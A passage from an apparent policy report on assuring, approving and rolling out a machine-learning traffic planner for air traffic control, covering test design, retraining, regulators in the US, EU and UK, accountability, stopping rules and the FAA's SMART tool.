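A common flaw is to count each radar return as a separate climb. With a return every six seconds, a six-minute climb produces 60 returns, so a test on "3,000 cases" may contain only 50 flights. Fifty climbs without a miss support a claim of about 94 per cent. If the developers also split the returns at random between training and testing, nearly every test flight will also have been used in training. Testing many models makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass by luck. If 20 inadequate models each have a 5 per cent chance of passing,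 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, so the reviewer needs to know how many models the team tried.

Robustness tests show whether small or plausible faults in the inputs cause large changes in the output. Some transponders report altitude only to the nearest 100 feet. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 150 feet between returns, but the reported gain is either 100 or 200 feet. A model that relied too heavily on the last two returns would calculate a climb rate that jumped between 1,000 and 2,000 feet a minute. Testers should also remove returns, delay them and enter the wrong aircraft type. A test report that covers only random noise is inadequate, because real faults tend to be systematic.

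Regulators have tried to make such checks more concrete. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the results of a two-year project to find practical ways to demonstrate learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined the completeness of data, performance on unseen cases, and robustness.

Developers of collision avoidance systems who use a neural network to compress the ACAS X table can compare the network with the original table, and Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design that keeps the compressed data correct. Developers of a forward planner have a harder task in this respect, because there is no table of correct climb rates for future flights.

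Staff can monitor the predictor in use by counting its misses each month. If the sector has 200 climbs a day, a predictor with the permitted miss rate of one in 1,000 should average about six misses in a 30-day month. If staff investigate whenever there are 12 or more, they will have a false alarm about once every four years and will detect a tripling of the miss rate within a month 95 per cent of the time. By then, however, there will have been about 18 bad predictions. Monthly counts can reveal a gradual decline, but they do not protect the aircraft involved. To protect those aircraft, the system has to check each input against the operating limits and switch to a wider, conventional estimate whenever an input is outside the limits.

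The monitoring plan should name who receives the counts and who can switch the predictor off. It should also specify how to treat climbs that controllers interrupt. Otherwise, the monitor will miss slow climbs because of the same bias that distorted the training data.

### When a retrained model needs a new case

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. They therefore count a retrained model as new software, even if the change is small, but sponsors do not have to discard all their earlier work.

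| Change | What sponsors can reuse | What they have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on a new computer | Requirements, data and training records | Tests of the installed software |
| Retraining on newer data within the same limits | Requirements, operating limits and the structure of the argument | Data checks, training records and all tests |
| New aircraft types or levels | Evidence about methods and tools | Hazard review, limits, data, training and tests |
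| Same model, but the planner acts without a controller | Data and training records | Hazard assessment and assurance level, then whatever that level requires |

The last two changes need a new case, because the claim has changed. Retraining within the same limits needs a new version of the existing case, even when the new model has a better score, because a better total can hide new errors. Suppose the old model misses 10 climbs in 10,000 and the new one misses 8, with only 2 in common. The new model then fails on 6 climbs that the old one predicted correctly. If those 6 are all by one aircraft type, controllers who have learned where the old model goes wrong will be watching the wrong climbs. A reviewer should ask for a climb-by-climb comparison of the two models.

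Regulators could approve the retraining procedure in advance, with fixed limits, tests and pass marks, and let sponsors release any version that passes. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises some changes to machine-learning software in medical devices this way. This approach would suit a climb predictor, which may need retraining every year or so as fleets and routes change. Each test would need new data, or developers would gradually fit the model to the test.

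A model that keeps learning in service is much harder to approve, because the test evidence always comes from an earlier version. At 200 climbs a day, collecting 3,000 test climbs takes 15 days. A predictor that updated every night would have changed 15 times before the results for the first version were complete. It could also learn from faulty radar data, or from traffic that the planner had rearranged. Two centres that started with identical models could later predict different paths for the same aircraft at their boundary.

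Lee and colleagues propose safety cases whose claims are connected to live measurements, so the case changes with the system. That would help people notice when a claim stops being true, but it cannot show in advance that an update will be safe. For early uses, the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends models that remain fixed within a defined operating domain, which is the sensible choice for a planner too.

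Some methods fall between a fixed model and one that learns in service. The climb predictor that Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti tested on British radar data updates its estimate of an aircraft's performance with each radar return. But what it learned from past flights stays fixed, so testers can replay complete climbs and get repeatable results. That makes it more like a conventional tracking filter than a model that learns in service. Sponsors should agree on how to classify such a method with the approving authority before they build anything that depends on it.

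### Whether following a process makes software safe

Critics of process standards object that compliance shows how people developed the software but doesn't measure how often it will fail. No accepted formula converts AL3 into a failure rate. Software can also be dangerous even if it meets all its requirements, because the requirements themselves may be dangerous. The two faults in version 7.0 of the TCAS II cockpit system were in the design of the orders it gave pilots, so code that traced perfectly to that design would have reproduced both.

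The assurance level can be based on a wrong assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had classed the hazard of the software activating unintentionally as "major", having assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. A planner's sponsors would make a similar assumption if they chose AL3 because the tactical controller would catch the planner's mistakes, and they need measurements from controllers to support it.

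No service record yet links the new objectives for learned software to fewer accidents. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* scored existing standards and guidelines against the objectives in an earlier version of the joint draft, and only three covered more than half. The existing documents therefore leave many of the draft's objectives uncovered, but a high score would not show that a model was safe, because the scores measured only coverage of the draft's own list.

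Defenders reply that nobody should read a process standard as a complete safety argument. Hazard analysis establishes what the software must do, and DO-278A gives reasons to believe that the code does it. Those reasons matter most for faults too rare for tests to find. An assessor who estimates a 1 per cent chance that a checker contains a fault has few sources of evidence for that figure, among them disciplined requirements, independent reviews and traceable code. The draft for learned models also goes beyond process by requiring models to meet stated performance thresholds.

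The reply is convincing for the checker, because a short list of requirements can describe everything the program should do. It is weaker for the climb predictor. If only one climb in 200 takes place on a very hot day, the predictor could miss a fifth of those climbs and still meet its 99.9 per cent threshold. Sponsors should therefore use compliance to support the claim that the software meets its requirements, and argue separately, as AMLAS calls for, that the requirements are enough to keep aircraft apart.

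## Who approves the change in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Evidence about a planner's software protects people only if someone with the power to refuse the planner reads it. This section considers the planner in the scope statement, whose speed changes take effect unless the planning controller vetoes them. In all three jurisdictions, the organisation that wants to use the planner also writes its safety assessment. The systems differ mainly in when someone else has to review that assessment.

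| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | The branch of the FAA that runs air traffic control | The air traffic provider | The provider, which is NATS for en route traffic |
| Who reviews it | The FAA's oversight service, in certain cases | The competent authority, if the change meets its criteria, and EASA for critical equipment | The Civil Aviation Authority, on similar criteria |
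| What the reviewer can refuse | Safeguards for high-risk hazards, and changes to separation standards | The safety argument or the equipment certificate | The safety argument |
| What the public mostly sees | Audits, accident reports and testimony to Congress | Little, because decisions and audit reports go to the provider | Little, except for reviews after major failures |
| Who monitors afterwards | The operating branch, overseen by the oversight service | The provider, audited by the authority | The provider, audited by the Authority |

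### The United States: one agency on both sides

The Air Traffic Organization is the branch of the FAA that runs the control centres. The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), an order that divides up the agency's safety duties, gives this branch primary responsibility for safe service. Before introducing a new system, the branch must carry out safety risk management, in which a panel describes the change, lists the hazards, rates the risk of each and adds safeguards until no risk is high. If the branch decides that a change does not need this process, it must record why.

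The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, a separate office, sets safety standards and checks that the Air Traffic Organization follows them. It must approve in advance the safeguards for any hazard whose initial risk is high and any change to the rules on separation standards, both of which matter for an AI planner. The Air Traffic Organization can accept medium and low risks itself.

The panel's first rating therefore largely determines whether the oversight service has a veto. Suppose the hazard is that the planner slows the wrong jet. If the panel decides the worst credible effect is a collision, the risk will probably be high and the oversight service must approve the safeguards. If it decides the tactical controller would catch the mistake, the worst credible effect might be only a loss of separation and the risk might be medium. The Air Traffic Organization could then approve its own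 planner by relying on the controller to catch the mistake, even though the planner may make that less likely.

The rule on separation standards might not close this gap. The planner would apply the same 5-mile minimum that controllers apply now, so the panel could argue that the standard has not changed. Sponsors should ask for a ruling before they start the assessment.

Some safeguards depend on people outside the Air Traffic Organization, such as flight crews, who would need a procedure for speed messages that expire. The FAA branches responsible for those people have to approve these safeguards before the oversight service can accept them. But the Air Traffic Organization can submit items for acceptance up to 30 days after it acts, so the oversight service might see this part of the case only after the planner was in use.

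The Air Traffic Organization must tell the oversight service about every planned panel, which the service may observe, and give it continuous access to the hazard records. The assessment must also include a plan for measuring performance when the system enters service and afterwards, to check the predictions. For this planner, the measurements should include how many speed changes fail to remove a conflict and how many of those the planning controller vetoes. If the oversight service finds a significant unsafe condition, it can order the Air Traffic Organization to stop a procedure.

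The order dates from April 2024, when the oversight service reported both to the FAA's administrator and to the head of aviation safety. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganisation in its history. One new office took over safety management work from five branches, and another organisation took over the oversight and certification work of the former aviation safety branch. It is under the deputy administrator, according to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026). The FAA did not specify in the announcement where the air traffic oversight service would be placed, so sponsors should confirm whose signature they need.

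The federal government's rules for its own use of AI would probably also apply to the planner. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and maintain suitable human oversight. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases, so the memorandum does not add an independent reviewer.

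### Auditors, accident investigators and Congress

Outside bodies can investigate the FAA, but they mostly do so after something has gone wrong. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an accident investigator independent of the FAA, found that systemic failures by the FAA and the Army had contributed (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). These included failures in safety oversight and risk management, and approval of a planner would depend on both processes.

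In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations. It also asked the Transportation Secretary to work with the FAA on an independent review of the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture, and asked the Transportation Department's Inspector General to audit the organisation's safety management at every facility and publish the results.

The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA may decline to make them. The NTSB asks for a reply to its recommendation letters within 90 days. It listed the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations among the factors that contributed to the collision.

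Scrutiny can still change how controllers work. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described one such change to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). A national review found that controllers in some busy airspace relied too heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it. In March 2026, 14 months after the collision, the FAA suspended the practice between helicopters and aeroplanes in that airspace.

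Congress can compel officials to explain themselves in public, but a hearing is not a step in approving a planner. Hearings can also be postponed, as a House hearing with the administrator was in November 2026 (Giaritelli, 2026, *Air traffic controllers dealt another blow as Bedford escapes oversight*).

### Whether to separate the operator from the regulator

The main argument for separating oversight from operation is that the FAA would be judging a planner it wants to use. The Air Traffic Organization and its overseers ultimately answer to the same administrator, who is responsible for modernising the system quickly. An official who refused a planner could delay one of the agency's main projects.

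The Washington collision gives this argument some support. The Air Traffic Organization's own policy, the FAA's *JO 1000.37C*, requires it to promote a culture in which people report hazards. But according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the NTSB heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. If controllers were afraid to report a planner's mistakes, the monitoring plan would make the planner look safer than it was.

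Opponents can reply that moving the regulator to another agency would not fix this. The 2024 order already gave the oversight service open access to data on air traffic incidents. Bedford told the subcommittee that the FAA had the data but had failed to act on it. A separate regulator could fail in the same way. Separation could also divide a small pool of experts and distract both organisations for years. In Britain, the regulator and the operator were already separate when one flight plan disabled both of NATS's flight-planning computers in 2023.

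A single collision cannot show which arrangement is safer, because nobody knows what a separate regulator would have done with the same warnings, but it does show that access to data is not enough. For a planner, the FAA could get much of the benefit of separation by changing one rule so that the oversight service must approve any system that can send a clearance without a controller's consent, whatever risk rating the panel gave it, and publish its reasons. The operator could then no longer decide whether it needs an independent review, though both offices would still answer to the same administrator.

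### The European Union: the argument, the equipment and the AI

In the European Union, an air traffic service provider must notify a competent authority, usually the national aviation regulator, of any change to its operational system, including changes it considers irrelevant to safety. EUROCONTROL's training slides, *Notification* (2019), quote the rule. The provider must also inform other affected providers and, where feasible, affected airlines. These notices are useful for a forward planner because a jet that it slows in one country may arrive late in the next.

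The authority then decides whether to review the provider's safety argument. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires it to consider how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider, and how severe the consequences of the change could be. If the combination is significant, the authority must review the argument. It would almost certainly have to do so for the first planner to send clearances by itself.

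The authority might not review later versions of the planner. After several updates, the provider would be familiar with the safety argument, and the authority could decide that the next update needs no review. Romania's regulator, AACR, for example, must examine and approve some system changes but does not need to examine routine ones. If a regulator classed a retrained model as routine, the planner's behaviour could change without anyone outside the provider checking it.

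The authority can prevent this when it approves the first version. It may approve an argument, approve it with conditions, or reject it with reasons. One condition should require the provider to submit every retrained model for review, at least until both sides agree on a retraining procedure. The authority must also coordinate with other authorities where necessary. For instance, a planner at the Maastricht centre would affect traffic over four countries.

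After approval, the authority audits the provider in a cycle of at most 24 months. It can extend the cycle to 36 months if the provider has managed hazards and changes well, and to 48 if the provider also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance. A planner retrained every year could go through four versions in the longest cycle, so sponsors should not treat the audits as monitoring of the planner. If the authority finds a serious breach, it can limit, suspend or revoke the provider's certificate.

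**Equipment.** The provider's argument covers the use of the planner in a particular place, but the equipment needs its own approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the basic law on aviation safety, allows for rules under which providers declare that their systems meet detailed specifications. Under more detailed rules from 2023, EASA itself certifies equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or communicate with pilots, but providers can still issue their own statement of compliance for flow management equipment.

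The planner in the scope statement would therefore need a certificate from EASA. A tool that only advised traffic managers would probably need just the provider's statement, even though bad advice could send too many flights into a sector. The authority's review of the provider's argument would then be the main outside check on that tool.

Like the review, the certificate has a weakness when the software changes. In its answers to questions from industry, EASA refers to minor changes that a manufacturer need not report and that leave the certificate unchanged. Sponsors should not assume that retraining is a minor change.

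The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the remaining rules would apply from August 2026, and those for AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI until no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

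These dates affect the planner mostly indirectly, because the Act largely leaves civil aviation to aviation law. The Act requires the Commission to consider its requirements for high-risk AI when writing new aviation rules, including those on air traffic services and equipment. Sponsors will therefore meet the Act mainly through the rules that EASA is drafting, and should plan around EASA's timetable.

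### The United Kingdom: similar rules, one regulator

The United Kingdom kept the European Commission's 2017 regulation in its own law after leaving the European Union. The provisions on notifying, reviewing and auditing changes have the same headings as in the EU version, but the Civil Aviation Authority issues the certificates. NATS would write the safety assessment for the planner and notify the Authority, which would decide whether to review it.

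The European rules on certifying equipment were made after Britain left the European Union and do not apply in Britain. NATS could offer an EASA certificate as evidence, but the Authority would still have to decide how far that evidence applied to British airspace. Without a certificate, the Authority's review of the safety argument would have to cover the planner's design as well as its use. The Authority would need staff who could assess a learned model's training data and an independent checker's proof.

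The AI Act does not bind a British provider using a planner in British airspace. The Authority's approach to AI starts from five broad principles: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. These are reasonable topics for a discussion, but they don't include a failure rate or a pass mark, so NATS would still have to agree on those with the Authority for each use.

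Britain has published unusually detailed reviews after air traffic control failures. In one, the panel and NATS disagreed about mapping how NATS's systems connect. Such disagreements would be more useful before a planner enters service, so the Civil Aviation Authority should publish at least a summary of the safety argument it approves and the conditions it attaches.

### Who answers for a bad plan

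Suppose the Authority approves the planner, and the planner later slows the wrong jet. The planning controller does not veto the change, and two aircraft pass 3 miles apart. The controller could blame the planner, the provider could blame the controller, and the supplier could point out that the regulator approved the software.

In the first of NASA's two July 2025 papers on automated separation, Lacher and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Responsibility is the obligation to carry out a task. Authority is the right to make decisions or give orders. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what someone did or failed to do. An organisation can delegate responsibility and authority to a machine, but accountability has to stay with people, individually or as an organisation. Accountability is different from liability, which is a legal obligation to pay for injury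 or damage.

Sponsors might compare the controller to a pilot using an autopilot, but the comparison works only if the controller has time to check each speed change. The pilot remains accountable because the pilot must keep watching the autopilot and can take over at any time. If a check takes 40 seconds, the controller can make three in a two-minute veto window, so when five speed changes arrive together, the last two go out unchecked. It would be unfair to hold the controller accountable for those two, but the provider can answer for them because it chose the length of the window.

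Controllers' ability to take over also depends on traffic. Lacher and colleagues call a person "on the loop" if they can intervene and take full control at any time, and "over the loop" if they can only guide the automation. If a sector holds more aircraft than controllers can manage unaided, switching off the planner does not give them full control. By accepting that many flights, the provider would have moved its controllers from "on the loop" to "over the loop".

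The safety case should therefore specify in advance who answers for each kind of failure. The entries below are a starting point.

| What went wrong | Who answers | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not meet its specification | The supplier | The provider, and the regulator if it certified the software |
| The veto window was too short, or traffic was too heavy | The provider | The regulator |
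| The controller saw a clear warning and ignored it | The controller | The provider |
| The regulator approved an argument with an obvious gap | The regulator | The legislature |

The provider is still responsible in the first and third entries, because it chose the supplier and trained the controller. The second entry is weaker than it looks in the United States, because the provider and the regulator are both parts of the FAA.

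Lacher and colleagues call accountability explicit if a law, regulation or contract sets it out, and implicit if people infer it from training or common practice. They think aviation can tolerate some ambiguity because it has reliable ways to find out what went wrong after an incident and prevent it from happening again. These depend on records and on a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes openly and the aim is to learn from them instead of punishing anyone.

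The investigation of the Washington collision shows how much a record can matter. The controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the airliner. But the NTSB's chair told Congress that, according to the cockpit recording, someone in the helicopter had pressed the transmit key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that" (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Without the recording, investigators might have concluded that the crew heard the instruction and ignored it.

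To investigate a bad plan, investigators would need a log of the planner's inputs and software version, the checker's result, what the controller's screen showed and the message the crew received. The log should also record who switched the planner on and why. The NTSB has recommended a similar log for control towers, to record when supervisors combine two controllers' positions and why.

### Linking permitted spacing to measured performance

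Everyone must know who is accountable and what level of performance that party has to achieve. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* proposes basing the separation minimum on a system's performance, an approach it calls Required Conflict Management Performance. A regulator could then authorise an operator to rely on an automated system as its only means of separation.

The proposal builds on performance-based navigation, in which an aircraft qualifies for a route by showing it can follow the route accurately enough, whatever equipment it uses. The paper describes qualitatively how different systems contribute to performance and suggests introducing the measure in phases.

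Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator allows at most a one in a million chance that two aircraft pass within half a nautical mile of each other. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the planned distance has to be at least half a mile plus 4.75 standard errors. A system with a standard error of 1 mile would need about 5.3 miles, and one with half that error would need about 2.9.

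The calculation depends on the assumption about rare errors. Faults such as lost messages and mistaken call signs do not follow a normal distribution and could easily be more common than one in a million. The measure would have to cover the whole chain, including data, communications and the crew's response. Otherwise, operators could qualify for closer spacing by improving the part that was already good.

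NASA designed the measure for aircraft that separate themselves, with no pilot or controller as a backup. Variable minimums are a bad idea for a ground planner, at least while controllers are the fallback, because a controller who takes over a full sector needs one minimum that applies to every pair of aircraft. Closer spacing would also leave less time to act. For two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each, cutting the minimum from 5.3 to 2.9 miles removes about nine seconds.

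The regulator could reuse the idea of a permission that depends on measured performance and shrinks when performance gets worse. It could keep the 5-mile minimum and apply the idea to the extra margin in the planner's predictions. For a right-angle crossing 20 minutes ahead, the planner needs a predicted distance of almost 17 miles. If monitoring showed that each jet's position error was growing at 18 knots instead of the expected 15, the required distance would rise to about 19 miles.

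The planner's authority could depend on measurements in the same way. If controllers vetoed fewer of the bad speed changes than the safety case assumed, the planner would return to level 3, where a controller has to accept each change. The approval should state the figure that triggers this, who measures it and who has to act, so that the provider does not have to decide whether to restrict its own planner when it has the most to lose.

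## Introducing the planner in stages, and how the FAA's SMART rollout compares

A rule that takes authority away from a failing planner works only if controllers can manage without the planner that same day. This is easiest at the start, when few flights depend on the planner. Sponsors should therefore introduce it in stages and write down beforehand the conditions for moving it up a stage or sending it back.

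### Five stages

The table gives a possible sequence for introducing the planner described in the scope statement. The figures are illustrative, and sponsors would have to derive their own from the safety case.

| Stage | Entry condition | Stop if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The planner has passed simulation and the examination, and has no link through which it could send anything | Prediction intervals labelled 95% contain fewer than 90% of outcomes in any group chosen beforehand | Disconnect it, since nobody uses its output |
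| Advice to traffic managers | Its forecasts were accurate in shadow operation for the sectors concerned, and controllers there know about it | Sectors that receive rerouted flights exceed their limits more often than before | The existing flow management tools, which staff have kept using |
| Advice to controllers | The independent checker works, and controllers have caught a stated share of faulty proposals in a simulator | Controllers catch a smaller share when tested again | Controllers resolve conflicts themselves, with no more flights than before |
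| Limited authority in quiet airspace | The regulator has approved the safety case, and controllers have passed unannounced take-over tests | The planner contributes to one loss of separation, or creates eight new conflicts in 1,500 speed changes | Return to advice while ensured separation protects the traffic |
| Wider authority | Each added sector, busier period or type of flight has its own scope statement and evidence | Any earlier limit is breached, or controllers can handle fewer aircraft unaided than the traffic cap assumes | Return to the previous limits and lower the cap |

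A planner's good record with traffic managers is weak evidence that it can advise controllers, because it can forecast how busy a sector will be and still be poor at predicting which two jets will come too close to each other. Sponsors should put each new function through shadow operation before it goes live, even if the same software has been advising traffic managers for years.

At the last stage, it is hard to preserve the ability to return to working without the planner. Airlines will have built schedules around the extra capacity, and some controllers will never have worked the sector without the planner. Sponsors could switch the planner off in one sector on a planned day each month and accept only as many flights as controllers can handle alone. This would delay some flights. If managers keep cancelling the exercise because traffic is too heavy, they have probably already lost the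 ability to return to working without the planner.

### What to measure in service

Losses of separation are the most serious events to count, but they are too rare to give early warning, especially in quiet airspace. For example, by the square law, a sector with 20 aircraft in it by day and 5 at night has a sixteenth as many conflicts per hour at night. At the rate used earlier, one conflict per ten flight hours in daytime traffic, the sector would have about one conflict in an eight-hour night. If the planner also acts on four false alarms for each real conflict, it sends about five speed changes a night.

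After 300 nights, the planner will have sent 1,500 speed changes in 12,000 flight hours. If no aircraft lost separation in that time, sponsors could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of losses was below one in 4,000 flight hours. That upper bound is two and a half times SESAR's limit for imminent losses. Using five similar sectors would provide the same flight hours in 60 nights, but the evidence would still come from quiet traffic and would not show how the planner performs with 20 aircraft.

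Overrides are more frequent but easy to misread. If controllers reject fewer proposals each month, the planner may be improving, or controllers may have stopped reading the proposals. Reviewers can find out which by examining a random sample of accepted proposals. Suppose controllers reject 10 proposals in 1,000, all with good reason, and reviewers estimate from the sample that controllers should have rejected another 30. Controllers are then catching only a quarter of the bad proposals, which reviewers could not tell from the 1 per cent rejection rate alone.

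Sponsors should also count how often the planner reverses its own proposals late. After a late reversal, a crew that has already turned north around a storm may need another instruction to turn back. Staff can count these reversals in shadow operation, before the plans affect any aircraft. If the planner reverses 30 per cent of the plans it makes two hours ahead but only 3 per cent of those it makes 40 minutes ahead, managers should treat the earlier plans as forecasts and wait before moving any aircraft.

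Staff should measure workload in the sector that receives the rerouted traffic, which may not be the one the planner was meant to relieve. Six flights sent around a storm add 20 per cent to the hourly traffic of a neighbouring sector that handles 30 flights an hour. If all six arrive in the same quarter-hour, they add 80 per cent to the seven or eight flights already due. Hourly averages would hide most of that peak, so staff should record the busiest quarter-hour and ask the tactical controller how hard it was.

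Staff can also track prediction error from the first day of shadow operation to the last stage. They should report it separately for each software version, using the same groups of flights as in the calibration tests, so that nobody credits a retrained model with an earlier version's good results.

### Stopping rules

Suppose the safety case allows one speed change in 500 to create a new conflict, an average of three in 1,500 speed changes. If staff stop the planner at the eighth new conflict in those 1,500, they have about a 1 per cent chance of stopping a planner that just meets the limit, a 26 per cent chance if its rate is double the limit, and a 91 per cent chance if its rate is four times the limit. To catch a doubling more reliably, sponsors would have to accept more false alarms or observe more speed changes.

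Staff can act on the day of the eighth conflict without waiting for the 1,500th speed change, because the count of conflicts can only go up.

The number of new conflicts that stops a stage has to be fixed before the stage begins. Otherwise, after seven new conflicts, people who want to continue will dismiss each one as unusual, perhaps because it happened near a storm or involved a rare aircraft type. The person who applies the rule should not be responsible for delivering the project on time. Restarting also needs a condition, for example that engineers have found the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

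The length of a stage should depend on the evidence it has produced as well as the time elapsed. Ninety days of fine weather would not show how the planner performs in storms, however many flights it handles. Sponsors could require each stage to last at least 90 days and include a minimum number of interventions and, say, ten days with severe weather.

### SMART as advice to traffic managers

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) belongs at the stage where the planner advises traffic managers. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) reports that the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract on 22 June 2026 for SMART and a larger product, Flow Management Data and Services. The larger product is to become the technical backbone of the FAA's Command Center, which manages traffic flows nationally. SMART will use that product's data to coordinate schedules and routes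 before aircraft depart. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that the contract is worth nearly $876 million over 12 years.

The FAA started using SMART 91 days later, on 21 September, for flights at Washington's three main airports. According to KUNR, Air Space Intelligence already had a similar product, Flyways AI, which dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use. That experience makes the short interval less alarming. But a dispatcher plans flights for only one airline, while the FAA has to fit every airline's flights into the same airspace.

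Public accounts differ on what SMART would do first. Before the contract, Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the initial demonstration would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. In October, Shepardson of Reuters reported a plan to begin by rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather. FedScoop reported that, at the launch, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the Command Center. A published scope statement would have settled which functions and airspace the first stage covered.

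People review SMART's output at three points. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, describes the sequence:

1. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where demand may exceed capacity.
2. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
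3. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace.
4. Managers at each facility decide whether to act.

This sequence of checks would probably catch a gross error, but it might miss a plausible one if the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers all rely on the same forecast. The local managers are probably the best safeguard, since they know things the data may not include, such as how a particular sector handles traffic from an unusual direction. The controller who receives a rerouted flight is not part of the sequence.

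SMART's strongest point is its fallback. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a planning layer alongside existing systems, so if SMART stops, managers should be able to return to the tools they used in August. The FAA will need a new fallback when Flow Management Data and Services replaces the old flow management system. Before retiring the old system, the FAA should show that managers can work safely without the new one.

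### What 180 reroutes can show

At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said of the rollout, "We slow roll this." Fifty days later, on 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to airspace managed by all 22 en route centres. The agency reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, or 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons in total.

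These results concern efficiency. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The comparison matters because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. If the FAA used SMART's own predictions of those times, the reported savings are probably too high. Managers tend to choose the reroutes with the largest predicted savings, and some of those predictions will be large only because they are wrong.

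The FAA has not reported whether any of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, such as overloading another sector. Even if none did, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the problem rate of 3 ÷ 180, or about 1.7 per cent per reroute. SMART averaged 3.6 reroutes a day, so the true rate could still be as high as one problem about every 17 days, which few people would accept.

To show that fewer than one reroute in 10,000 causes a problem, the FAA would need about 30,000 reroutes without a problem. At the Washington pace, this would take 23 years. If each of the 22 centres produced as many reroutes as Washington, it would take a little over a year. This favours expanding early, while SMART only gives advice that people can ignore. But the extra reroutes provide evidence about safety only if someone has defined what counts as a problem and is looking for it in the sectors that receive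 the flights.

The number of recommendations is also missing, and the decision about expansion should depend on it. If facilities accepted 180 out of 200, they either found the advice useful or approved it without much thought. If there were 2,000 recommendations, facilities rejected about nine in ten, and people in the process were making most of the decisions themselves.

The first 50 days, from 21 September to 10 November, were a poor test of a tool that the FAA wants mainly for bad weather, because Washington's summer thunderstorms were mostly over and its winter storms had yet to start. On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool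 Is Still in Validation*. The FAA could check this by replaying data from the day of the storm, using only the information SMART would have had at the time.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The agency ruled out SMART as a cause. Duffy said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main computer systems that controllers use near airports and en route (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Air Space Intelligence also denied that its software was responsible (Boston 25 News, *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*).

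The fault was in the telecommunications network. Bedford told the House subcommittee that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. A flood of signals then overwhelmed a backup copper line. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) also reports L3Harris's account that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse.

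The accounts differ on the details, but both put the fault in the network. L3Harris had an obvious interest in blaming someone else's software, which makes the agreement more convincing. There is no good reason to treat the ground stop as evidence against SMART.

The episode illustrates the value of a stopping rule. After the failed attempt in October, the FAA and its contractor could have ruled out another attempt until someone found the cause. Bedford promised closer surveillance of the contractor. The fault was also harder to explain to the public because the FAA had changed two parts of its system within three days. Where possible, sponsors should leave enough time between a planner's expansion and other major work to tell their effects apart.

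Duffy's point about separate systems covers only software faults, though. Bad advice from SMART can still overload a sector if a manager accepts it.

### The dispute over the rollout

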